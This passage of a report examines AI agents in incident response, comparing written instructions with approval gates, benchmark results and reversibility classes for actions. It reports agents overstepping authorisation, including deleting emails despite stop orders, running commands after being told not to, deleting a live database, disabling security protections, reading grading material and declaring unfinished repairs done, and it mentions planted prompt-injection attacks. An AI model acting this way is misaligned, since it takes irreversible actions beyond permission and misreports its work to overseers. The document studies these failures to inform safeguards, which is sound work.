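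The real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task exceeds that limit, the software around the model typically condenses the earlier text. The instruction to wait seems to have been lost in this step, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer hosting the agent.

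Afterwards she asked whether the agent remembered the rule, and it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the rule was gone, but the agent may have found the text again or simply agreed with the question. The explanation is therefore likely but not proven. The sequence of events is clearer. The rule failed without any attacker, on a bigger version of a job where it had always worked. The order to stop also failed, because it was one more message for the agent to read.

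An instruction makes some actions less likely, but it is only text that the model reads along with the task, the logs and everything else. An approval gate works regardless of what the model reads, because it requires something from an authorised person that the model can't supply itself. If a deletion would still fail when the model ignored every instruction, there is a gate. Crane makes the same point about the standing instructions that vendors give their agents: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

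By that test, Lemkin's freeze, Yue's request to wait and the rules in Crane's project were instructions. Replit's later ban on changing production data is an enforced limit. Kiro's request for authorisation is a gate as long as the user leaves it switched on.

Enforced limits can also fail. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent to planning. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. Still, programmers can find such a bug, fix it and test the fix, which is much easier than establishing that a model will follow a written instruction in every situation.

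A limit also has to cover every route to a destructive action. Railway's own agent holds destructive changes for a user to review, and its website gave users 48 hours to change their minds. The agent at PocketOS used neither route, so neither safeguard applied. Google Cloud's safeguards had a similar gap when it deleted UniSuper's private cloud. The later section on the path from approval to execution covers how companies build gates that hold on every route.

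Instructions still help: in the experiment with falsely accused agents, a written rule produced most of the improvement without any gate. But a rule that usually holds is not enough for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent follows a rule 99% of the time and has 200 independent occasions to break it, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A team could accept that risk for restarts, but not for deletions without a backup, where one mistake is enough to do permanent damage.

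### How often agents exceed their authority

Anecdotes can't show how often agents exceed their authorisation, because people rarely report an agent that waited as it was told. Zhang, Li and colleagues, mainly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, tried to measure this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. For each case they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions lay outside the permission. In one, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. This allows the agent to read the forum but not to post from the user's account, yet one agent posted there and published sensitive code.

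The researchers turned the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of temptation. They ran every task with four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash), each at two levels of reasoning effort and with three kinds of agent software, which made 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The test system deliberately didn't block the forbidden actions, and it always left a permitted way to finish the task. The agent could contact a simulated user at any time, but the user never made contact first and refused requests for anything forbidden. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the records. A human checked 100 of its judgements on whether the agent had overstepped and agreed with 97.

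Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. The rate was almost the same among runs that completed the task (19.1%), so finishing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority. More reasoning made no overall difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high).

Zhang and colleagues compared matched tasks in which the forbidden action would or would not do direct harm, such as losing data or money. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. So a company can't assume that an agent will become much more careful as the stakes rise. In a second matched comparison, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted in their material (17.6%). One of the ordinary pressures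 is an input too large for the model to hold, so that a limit set early on gets blurred or lost. This seems to have happened to Yue's email agent.

The 19.2% comes from tasks built around situations that had already tempted agents, so it doesn't show how often everyday jobs go wrong. Only 32 of the 286 tasks concern software development, every run was meant to last five minutes or less, and the services were simulated. An on-call agent with good permissions might do far better. But the count misses any forbidden actions that the researchers hadn't listed in advance. The chance of at least one violation also grows with repeated runs. When the team ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination, 24.3% of the pairings of agent and task included a violation.

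Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The gap remained after adjusting for model, software, effort and type of work, but it is still only an association, since the tasks or models in which agents ask may differ in other ways. Unlike most real users, the simulated user was always reachable and never tired of answering.

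The timing of the questions is more worrying. In 313 runs, an agent both contacted the user and did something unauthorised, and in 214 of those it first made contact after the unauthorised action. A company that relied on the agent to decide when to ask would have received the question too late in those 214 runs, even if someone had been ready to answer.

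## Diagnosis and repair by models: Anthropic's on-call team and the benchmarks

An agent that never exceeds its authority can still misdiagnose a failure and choose the wrong repair. The more often models make such mistakes, the stronger the case for requiring human approval. If models diagnosed and repaired failures more reliably than the engineers who approve their work, waiting for an engineer would mostly add delay.

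Alex Palcuie's team uses Claude to keep Anthropic's Claude models running. The team has unlimited access to the model, and the researchers who work on it sit nearby. Even so, when asked in a talk published in August 2026 whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents, Palcuie answers "no" and points out that his team is still hiring. But since about January he has turned to Claude before opening his monitoring dashboards.

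### Server errors that turned out to be fraud

On New Year's Eve 2025, some requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began failing with server errors. Palcuie asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to investigate. He had already written it a guide to how a request travels through the system, and another file explained where the company keeps its data.

Within seconds the agent traced the errors to a fault in the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks, so the agent looked for what had changed that night. It examined some of the failing requests and found that the fault appeared when a request contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all of them had started at roughly the same time. They belonged to a batch of about 4,000 accounts, opened at a rate of nine a minute with email addresses that followed the same pattern. The other 3,800 had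 been unused since December 28. The agent concluded that this was fraud and that the server errors were a side issue.

Palcuie says that without the agent he would have looked only at the errors, filed a bug report for another team, and not called in the account abuse team on a holiday. So the agent changed his response as well as saving him time.

The agent's evidence for fraud consisted of correlations, but each new query could have disproved that explanation. If the 22-image requests had come from long-standing customers with nothing else in common, the explanation would have failed.

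### A lost cache that looked like heavy traffic

Claude has repeatedly got another kind of incident wrong because of how language models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. With the simplest method, the model would process the whole text again for every token, so by the thousandth token it would have processed the first one a thousand times.

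To avoid this, the servers first process the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and save some intermediate results for each token, known as its key and value. These results don't change as the text grows, so the servers can look them up each time they produce another token. The saved results, called the KV cache, can take up gigabytes and are easily lost. When they are lost, the servers have to process many prompts again, which takes computing power that nobody had set aside.

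Palcuie's graph of such an incident shows requests roughly doubling just as errors appear, then both falling together later. Every time he shows Claude this graph, Claude answers that demand has risen and that he should add servers. But the lost cache caused both increases. Without it, the servers repeat work they had already done, which looks like extra demand, and errors appear as they become overloaded.

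The graph fits either explanation, so an engineer has to check other evidence. Users would be sending more requests if demand had risen, whereas a failed cache would make the servers reprocess earlier prompts. Palcuie checks for a lost cache because he has seen this outage many times in the past year.

He has corrected Claude on this point six or seven times. Adding the correction to its standing instructions works for this kind of incident, but he expects the same mistake in "the other 99 situations". He also thinks a new colleague would believe the explanation straight away, which matters if that colleague is approving the repair.

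Adding servers is easy to reverse, so a rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions would not prevent this mistake. The company would lose money and time while the cache stayed broken. That loss is tolerable, but the same misreading could also lead an agent to delete old data to make room.

### What four benchmarks measure

Palcuie's account describes one engineer's experience, mostly with models that have since been replaced. A benchmark gives different agents the same set of faults, whose causes the testers already know. Four recent benchmarks use Kubernetes, software that starts, restarts and connects programs across a group of machines.

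*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 90 problems in live test systems, one at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces about sixty faults within an hour, so several are active at once. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks built around an online shop, a business management program and a workplace chat system. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) covers only diagnosis, and its latest scores are on Artificial Analysis' web page, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

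| Benchmark | What the agent can see | What it can change | Best diagnosis score | Best repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, by Clark and colleagues | Metrics, logs, the paths of individual requests, the state of the system | Almost anything that Kubernetes controls | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| SRE-Marathon, by Tian and colleagues | The same, plus alerts and source code | Restarts, rollbacks, settings and code, subject to a filter that blocks forbidden actions | 49.1% of faults located | 2.4% of faults repaired in time |
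| Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues | Metrics and logs, and source code in some tasks | Only what each task permits | Not scored | 64.3% |
| ITBench-AA, by Artificial Analysis | Saved records of 59 incidents | Nothing | 56.2% | Not tested |

The benchmarks define success so differently that a higher percentage in one row does not mean a better agent.

In SREGym, the agent first submits a written diagnosis. Another model grades it on nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far it reaches, and the diagnosis must pass at least seven. A human expert agreed with 95 of 100 of the model's verdicts. To grade the repair, a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy. The best combination of agent and model got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7% of runs.

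When Clark and colleagues added brief, harmless disturbances like those in any real system, diagnosis got worse for every combination. The agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In one problem, somebody had changed a database password. An agent found that it could reach the database over the network but not log in, and it mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause, yet it still blamed a memory shortage. This supports Palcuie's complaint, although the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which are no longer the best models.

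ITBench-AA has scores for newer models. The agent searches the saved records of an incident and lists the components that caused it. If it misses any true cause, it scores zero. Otherwise its score is the share of its list that is correct, so an agent that names the only true cause and one wrong component gets 50%. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview (55.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (52.5%).

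Investigating for longer did not help. At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 steps and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 steps and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models which over-investigated tended to add symptoms to their diagnoses that had merely occurred at the same time. These models also blamed the software that the testers had used to create the faults, a mistake that could not occur in a real incident.

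Agents have still improved quickly since 2025. Jha et al. (2025) reported in *ITBench*, the predecessor of ITBench-AA, that the best agents of the time resolved only 11.4% of such incidents. The two benchmarks use different scoring, so the rise to 56.2% is only a rough measure of progress.

### Repair under pressure

SRE-Marathon is the benchmark most like a terrible night on call. Every two minutes, the agent receives the alerts so far and its own earlier notes, and has 110 seconds to work. Each fault disappears by itself after four to twelve minutes, and only a repair made before then counts. For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for linking an alert to the right incident, another third if it also finds the cause, and the last third if it then repairs the fault. The testers convert the total to a score out of 100 and halve it if the agent attempts a forbidden action, though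 none of the agents did.

An agent could therefore score 67 without repairing anything. The best score was 41.3, and nearly all of it came from sorting alerts and locating faults. A program with fixed rules and no language model came second with 33.5 and had the highest repair rate, 2.4%.

These results probably make agents look worse than they are. Tian and colleagues tested only two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of less than $8 a run, with about six faults active at any time. With five faults in a shorter run, one of the same agents fully handled 16.7% of them, compared with none in the longer run. But the test shows how slow trial and error can be. In one case, Claude Code identified the right service, made two settings changes that didn't help, tried a patch that the filter rejected, and then chose the correct rollback. The fault expired two minutes later, before the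 rollback took effect.

Incident-Arena is the best guide to how well late-2026 models repair faults. An agent has an hour to make a repair, which must pass two sets of checks. The first confirms that the service runs normally for three minutes under continued traffic. The second confirms that the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, that protected data are intact, and that the agent changed only what the task allowed. Averaged over all levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 54%, Claude Fable 5.1 44% and Grok 4.7 26%. For eight of the models, the pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

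The agents often found a repair easily but still failed the run. They typically made their first correct change after 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs they made every change in the testers' own solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. About half of the other 672 failed because the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered. Most of the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes. In 38 runs, for example, an agent set a limit on database connections correctly and then raised it too far.

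An engineer would have been right to approve the correct change at the start of such a run, but the run would still have failed. Approving a single command does not cover later changes or the decision to stop.

### How often repairs do harm

Most benchmarks count failed repairs rather than harmful ones. In 448 of the 1,948 failures that Fu and colleagues classified, the agent had changed a setting that the task didn't allow it to change. They could identify the setting in 439 of these failures. In 261 of the 439, it belonged to a different part of the system from the fault, and in another 51 it was a protected database setting. An engineer can usually restore a changed setting, so the figure of 448 doesn't measure irreversible actions.

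SRE-Marathon measured harm to users directly, by comparing the amount of failed or slow traffic with a run in which nobody responded to the faults. Six of the 18 combinations of method and model left users worse off than doing nothing, although one of those differences was under 1%. In the worst case, a method that reads current records and writes one repair plan at a time increased the disruption by half. Only 1.5% of its actions fell outside the services affected by the incident, so confining the agent to those services would have prevented little of the added disruption. Each figure is an average of just three runs, so chance may explain some of the differences.

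*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 106 problems in live databases. Across 848 runs, the agents diagnosed the problem correctly in 32.7% and achieved the desired result in 19.6%, but did so safely in only 12.4%. More than a third of the apparently successful repairs therefore broke a safety constraint. Human database administrators repaired 93.4% of problems safely, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

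That is the strongest evidence here for keeping a person involved in database repairs, but it may already be out of date. Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, and two of their systems used GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 56.24 out of 100 on *DiagDBench* (2026), a November test of database diagnosis and repair. The two tests use different tasks and scoring, so the later score doesn't show how much of the gap has closed. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. may also score lower than 93.4%.

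*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of agent and model full control of test machines for 12 tasks and checked for dangerous commands. A model reviewed the logs of 515 attempts, and the final results flag 27 of 16,511 commands. Of these, 22 were attempts to find or read the grading material, which matters more for the reliability of the scores than for the safety of live systems. Two switched off a security protection across a whole group of machines to get round one faulty rule. Only three destroyed files, but these included deleting a live copy of a database and wiping a machine to make it rejoin its group.

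Most commands only read information, so three in 16,511 understates the risk. Three in 515 attempts is about one in 170, and a large company may have that many incidents in a few weeks. The true rate could be higher, because unflagged commands may not have been checked.

Gao and colleagues also found that diagnosis can destroy data. In one task, the agent has to recover a damaged database whose latest changes are still in a separate file, the write-ahead log. Opening the database before copying that file, even just to read it, can make the database software discard the log and the evidence needed for the recovery. Of the 18 combinations, 13 made this kind of mistake at least once. A gate that stops only deletions and changes would still let an agent open the database.

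ORCA-bench tests diagnosis from recorded data. Its agents change nothing, so it can't show harmful repairs. But it includes 195 cases with no fault, which matter because the right response to a false alarm is to leave the system alone. Fu and colleagues report that the weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

### Why a correct diagnosis doesn't settle the action

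*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of language models on 302 incidents. The strongest models named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a method had identified both the service and the type of fault, it chose an invalid repair in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases, depending on the method.

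For example, one service may be unable to find another because DNS, the address directory, is faulty. A model can diagnose this correctly and then restart the service, which doesn't help because the fault is in DNS and has to be repaired there. Similarly, if a rule is sending traffic to the wrong place, the old rule has to be restored, and restarting the service that receives the traffic doesn't help.

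Agents did better in SREGym, where repairs succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs with a correct diagnosis. The tasks and models differ, but a likely reason is that SREGym's agents could see the result of a repair and try again, whereas Qi and colleagues scored a single plan. Repairs in SREGym also succeeded in 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong diagnosis. Stratus, an agent that can undo a failed attempt, averaged 1.88 attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.82 after a wrong one.

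Trial and error is a reasonable way to fix a live system, for engineers as well as agents, as long as each failed attempt leaves the system recoverable. If an agent permanently deletes the wrong table, trying another won't fix the mistake. An irreversible action has to be right the first time, and a repair rate that includes second and third attempts will overstate how often it is. So a company that trusts an agent with restarts because of its good repair rate shouldn't trust it with deletions for the same reason.

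An agent can also choose the right kind of repair but apply it to the wrong target. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026) separates these two decisions in a test with 600,572 sales records, some of them corrupted. The agent has to choose the correction and say which records should receive it. It could recognise that some amounts had doubled and correctly decide to halve them, but do so for a whole region when only one product was affected. GitLab's engineer and Atlassian's reviewers made the same kind of mistake, where the command was correct but the target was wrong.

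Finally, the best action may depend on priorities that aren't in the data. Palcuie says that Claude doesn't know a system's ten-year history or why a team never tested its standby database. It may therefore recommend switching to that database, unaware that nobody is sure it works. At the invented shop, the agent correctly blames the new checkout page. But suppose the shop released that page because its payment company will switch off the old payment method at six in the morning. A rollback at 3:04 would work only until then. If that deadline is only in an email to the sales manager, the agent can't discover it by reasoning better about the logs.

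The New Year's Eve fraud raises the harder question of how many wrongly suspended customers are acceptable in order to stop a fraud quickly. Somebody has to decide that, and the answer isn't in the logs. Suspending all 4,000 accounts would have stopped the suspicious traffic, but it would also have locked out any genuine customers who fit the pattern. Google's mistaken suspension of Railway shows how much damage that can do. Palcuie couldn't have checked the accounts properly, because he had no access to the personal data.

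A company can write down some of its priorities, which will help agents make better choices. SREGym includes a problem in which one fault affects customers and another affects only an internal monitoring tool, and the agent should recognize that the first is more urgent. But people often don't notice that a priority matters until an incident brings it into conflict with another. An approver can help only if they know about the conflict or know whom to ask, and an on-call engineer who has never heard of the payment deadline will approve the rollback.

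### What engineers stop learning

Even a good approver may lose that skill over time. Palcuie worries about engineers who only approve actions, partly because of how engineers become competent. He thinks senior engineers handle incidents well because they have been burnt by earlier outages and have watched others find faults. Like Kalache, he fears that junior engineers who never handle the easy incidents will be unprepared for the hard ones.

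He also worries about incentives. Companies have tended to put a small team on call for an important system because people who are woken by a fault will make sure to remove its cause the next day. If an agent restarts the faulty program every night without waking anyone, nobody has enough reason to fix the cause.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators' attention drifts within about half an hour if little happens. They also lose skills they don't use, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than normal.

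Bainbridge added that this decline can stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant do it well because they used to run the plant by hand, but their successors have never done so. Today's approvers are mostly engineers who learned by repairing systems themselves, so people hired five years from now may not be as good at catching an agent's mistakes.

She also argues that a company often installs a machine because it can process more information, and do so faster, than a person can. The person then can't check its decision by working through the same information in the time available, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. This applies directly to an engineer who is asked for approval and has four minutes to read a diagnosis that draws on thousands of log lines. The engineer may still be able to judge whether the shop can do without a particular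 table, which takes far less reading.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google answer that manual skills which can't scale aren't worth preserving. They are surely right about many skills. Engineers shouldn't move a database to a standby machine by hand just for practice when a program does it far faster. Palcuie partly agrees. He would be delighted if models took over the obvious rollbacks, which would free engineers to prevent whole classes of incident.

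But the people who design the limits have to know how the system fails, and engineers currently learn much of that by repairing it. Engineers also still have to step in when automation breaks, as Amazon's did in the DynamoDB outage. Someone who had only ever approved an agent's suggestions would have had little experience of repairing the system themselves.

Practice doesn't have to come from real outages, which narrows the disagreement. Bainbridge recommended simulators and regular periods of manual control, and the live test systems that researchers have built for agents could also train people. Google's position is reasonable for a company that pays for such training, but much riskier for one that uses none of the hours it saves on routine incidents for practice. For irreversible actions, the most important exercise to keep is restoring a backup, since an engineer who has never done it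 will struggle to judge whether a deletion can be undone.

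## Reversibility Classes: sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Whether a company can undo a deletion depends on facts it can establish before an outage, such as where the backups are and who can restore them. Waghmare and Sufi propose writing those facts down in advance and using them to put each action into one of five Reversibility Classes. Software then lets the action run or holds it for a person, according to its class, so no model has to judge the danger during an incident.

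### The five classes

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, whoever acted can write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
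| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or the physical world | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or make up for | Never act without explicit authorisation |

The software that Waghmare and Sufi released is a little simpler. It requests approval for actions in class R2 or higher and leaves R0 and R1 actions to the agent's existing permissions.

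R1 matters most for automation because it is the highest class in which an agent may change something without asking. All three of its conditions must hold. For example, changing access to a folder isn't R1 if only an administrator can restore the old permissions, or if a stranger has already opened the folder, even if an audit log shows exactly who used to have access.

A tool's name isn't enough to choose a class. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which uses a similar four-level scale, gives the example of a bulk delete, far more dangerous without a filter than with one. Waghmare and Sufi therefore start each tool at the class of its broadest effect, then add rules that check the arguments, meaning the details supplied with the command. The first matching rule sets the class, and if none matches, the starting class stands. A tool that nobody has classified gets R4.

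A rule that lowers a command's class should describe a narrow form of the command that is known to be safe. Checking that dangerous words are absent isn't enough. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

Rules of this kind work only if a call's arguments show whether it is dangerous. Atlassian's deletion script accepted the IDs of both apps and entire customer sites, so a rule would have had to look up each ID or treat every call as R4.

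A company can also lower an action's class by saving the earlier state first, which Waghmare and Sufi call capture. It has to declare what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. If the software doesn't receive confirmation of the copy before the action runs, the original class applies. Saving a file before editing it can't lower the class of a payment, a disclosure or an automatic process that the edit sets off. The classifier doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete, so the company is responsible for both.

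### Classifying the shop's options

Applied to the invented online shop, with two further actions added, the definitions give these results:

| Action | Class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | R0 | The class stays the same, but sending anything to an unapproved outside address afterwards becomes R4 |
| Restart the database | R3 | The operator can record a reason for lowering it to R2 |
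| Edit a settings file after saving a copy | R1 | R4 if the copy fails, and a higher class if a running program acts on the new settings |
| Drop the "tmp" table | R4 | A backup, depending on who can restore it |
| Delete a storage volume that holds its own backups | R4 | R3 if the hosting company has another copy and is known to restore it on request |
| Email the customers | R4 | Nothing, once the email is meant for people outside the company |

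The restart seems out of place in R3 because it is compensable, which would make it R2 by the test of recovery alone. Waghmare and Sufi put every change to availability in R3, and they acknowledge that the class combines two different ideas. Followed literally, the policy would require waking an engineer for each restart. A sensible operator would lower restarts to R2 and approve a set number in advance, such as two a night. The same rule puts disconnecting a hacked machine in R3, although someone can usually reconnect it. Security teams disagree about whether disconnection should wait for approval.

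Dropping the table shows how much the surroundings matter. The identical command can belong to four different classes:

- It is R1 if the agent has just saved a full copy and can write it back itself, and no outsider uses the table.
- It is R2 if the agent can restore last night's backup and the shop can do without the few rows added since.
- It is R3 if only the database team can restore the backup.
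- It is R4 if there is no backup.

Even in the R1 case, the saved copy may expire before anyone needs it. If the shop keeps the copy for thirty days, it will probably be gone by tax time, when somebody notices the mistake. The copy therefore has to last at least as long as people might take to notice that the data is missing.

The class of the email is debatable. *Task-State Governance* would treat a mistaken email as compensable, but Waghmare and Sufi always class intentionally delivering content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Their version is stricter about leaked addresses, which a correction can't undo, but it also puts a wrong apology in the same class as destroying the tax records. They intend companies to consider severity separately, which is essential for customer messages. The shop could reasonably authorise a fixed notice saying that it is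 investigating, and require approval for anything the agent writes itself.

### What the tests measured

Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility classes for 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. They put 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4, and only 88 in the three classes between. This shows that people can apply the classes to real tools, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because Waghmare and Sufi drafted and audited them with the help of AI.

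Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The rating matched the draft label for 75 tools, was higher for 67, and was lower for six. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so the comparison doesn't measure accuracy or independent agreement. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong. The AI rated a tool for searching web pages as R0 and missed an option that writes the results to a file.

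The reviewer kept the draft label for 30 of the 34 sampled R4 tools, but for only one of the 31 tools drafted as R1. The reviewer moved the other 30 up, mostly because of different assumptions about who might have seen the change or who could reverse it. Each move means that an agent needs approval for an action it could otherwise have taken by itself. People may find it fairly easy to recognise an action that nobody can undo, but much harder to agree that an action is safe to automate.

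The remaining figures come from a replay by Waghmare and Sufi, who took 2,158 recorded runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two existing benchmarks and worked out where different rules would have stopped the agent. In 949 of the runs, testers had planted a malicious instruction in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could tell which action had carried it out in 29 of the 47.

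Their software would have required approval for all 29 of those actions. A simple rule that requires approval for writes but not reads would have caught 18. The software caught the other 11 only because it treated fetching a web page as a possible data leak, since the address an agent requests can itself contain a secret. When the analysts treated fetching a page as ordinary reading, their software also caught 18. The result supports watching for data leaving through apparently harmless tools, but it gives no evidence that the five classes themselves catch more attacks, or about accidents like the one at PocketOS.

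On the 1,209 runs with no attack, the software would have made 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run and more than one for every five actions. The simple rule would have made 1,895. A rule based on high severity would have made 1,087, but caught only nine of the 29 attack actions.

These figures are disappointing if sorting actions is meant to interrupt people less often. Saving copies of files would have avoided only one of the 1,904 requests. The tasks involved banking, travel, office work and customer service, where few actions met the conditions for R1. Incident response might be different. The replay also can't show what would have happened after a request, and a person might have approved all 29 attacks.

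### What an undo can destroy

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works in practice, and these experiments are more useful than the replay for designing automatic repair. They compared three methods. Simply restoring a saved file erased a colleague's later edits. The other two methods were more careful. One restored the saved copy only if nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit, and the other merged the versions to remove the agent's change and keep everyone else's. The merge worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, both careful methods left the file alone for a person to sort out.

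Databases had the same problem. An agent created a table, somebody else added a row, and dropping the table then returned the database exactly to its starting state. An automatic check against that state would have passed, even though the other person's row was gone. In Git, the agent committed a change and a colleague committed another on top of it. The usual command for going back one step then removed the colleague's commit from the current version history and left the agent's in place.

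Recovery can also depend on details that no tool label could include. When the tester reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a simple text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a more elaborate editor. All these tests were small and used artificial data, and nobody made changes during recovery. They still show that having an undo command is a poor reason to skip approval. A company also has to test whether the undo preserves other people's later work.

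Even good recovery software can't undo some effects. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. The withdrawal cancels the offer but doesn't reverse what the supplier has done. The only protection is to control when outsiders can see the offer.

They also describe what happens when nobody knows whether an action worked. If an agent sends a payment and receives no reply, sending it again may pay twice, and issuing a refund may refund a payment that never went through. This is a serious problem for incident response because an overloaded system is especially likely not to reply, so agents may have the least reliable information about what to undo when they most need to undo something.

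An agent can't infer from an action's reversibility class whether the action is safe to retry. Deleting the same record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but the deletion may be permanent. Adding two servers is easy to reverse, but an agent that repeats the command after a lost reply adds four. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that no single scale can capture everything about an action that an automatic repair system must take into account.

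Vanlightly recommends preparations that make recovery possible without relying on the agent's own account of events. They include a journal that records each operation before it runs, data stored in versions that nobody can overwrite, and read-only backups. These would also help an engineer recover from a person's bad command, and a company can adopt them without classifying any actions.

### Searching for a way back

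*POLAR* describes software that looks for a way back before each action. A human author, the curator, first writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed. When an agent proposes an action, the software searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo it. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1:

- A step that exactly reverses the action scores *w*, the curator's confidence in the entry.
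- If the reversal works only under some condition, it scores *w* when the condition currently holds and 0 when it doesn't.
- A step that only compensates scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* stands for something nobody gets back, such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses up something irreplaceable, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. For example, a step with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81 and passes. With a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.72, and the software blocks the action.

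Scoring a recovery by its weakest step sensibly lets a single irreversible effect stop an action. But a recovery with ten doubtful steps can then score as well as a recovery with one. If each step had an independent 0.81 chance of working, all ten would work only about 12% of the time. The scores aren't meant as probabilities, but an engineer relying on the recovery would care about the chance that every step works. The software also doesn't run the sequence to check it.

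Engineers can inspect each refusal, see which step had no known reversal, and correct the entry if it is wrong. This is an advantage over relying on a model's opinion. Under Reversibility Classes, somebody must assign each action's class beforehand, whereas *POLAR*'s software calculates a score from the available reversals and the current state. Both methods depend on people describing the tools correctly.

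The researchers tested the software with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test with almost every kind of reversal switched off, the software blocked nearly every change the agent tried to make, yet one model's airline score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full search. The benefit may therefore have come from stopping a weak agent from acting, rather than from finding ways to undo its actions.

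At the shop, the software often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which can be what a customer wants. The score of one of the better models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily mistakes, so software that can only refuse them will block useful work. An approval gate at least lets a person agree to them. *POLAR* includes a version that checks for the customer's consent by searching the last three messages for words such as "ok" or "please", which may refer to something else. *POLAR* reports no reliable results for this version.

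### When the instructions change halfway

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions for a different purpose, which is to learn how well an agent can adapt when its user changes the instructions partway through a job. Their four classes are idempotent (they use this to mean that the action changes nothing outside the agent), reversible, compensable and irreversible. When a new instruction conflicts with an earlier action, the agent can adapt with no loss if the action was idempotent and usually with little loss if it was reversible. A compensable action always leaves some loss, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new instruction in full.

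Zhai and colleagues sum this up as "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". The principle follows from their definitions rather than from experiments, but it usefully implies that a better model can't unsend an email, though better tools might delay sending it. They suggest adding ways to compensate for actions and leaving irreversible steps until last.

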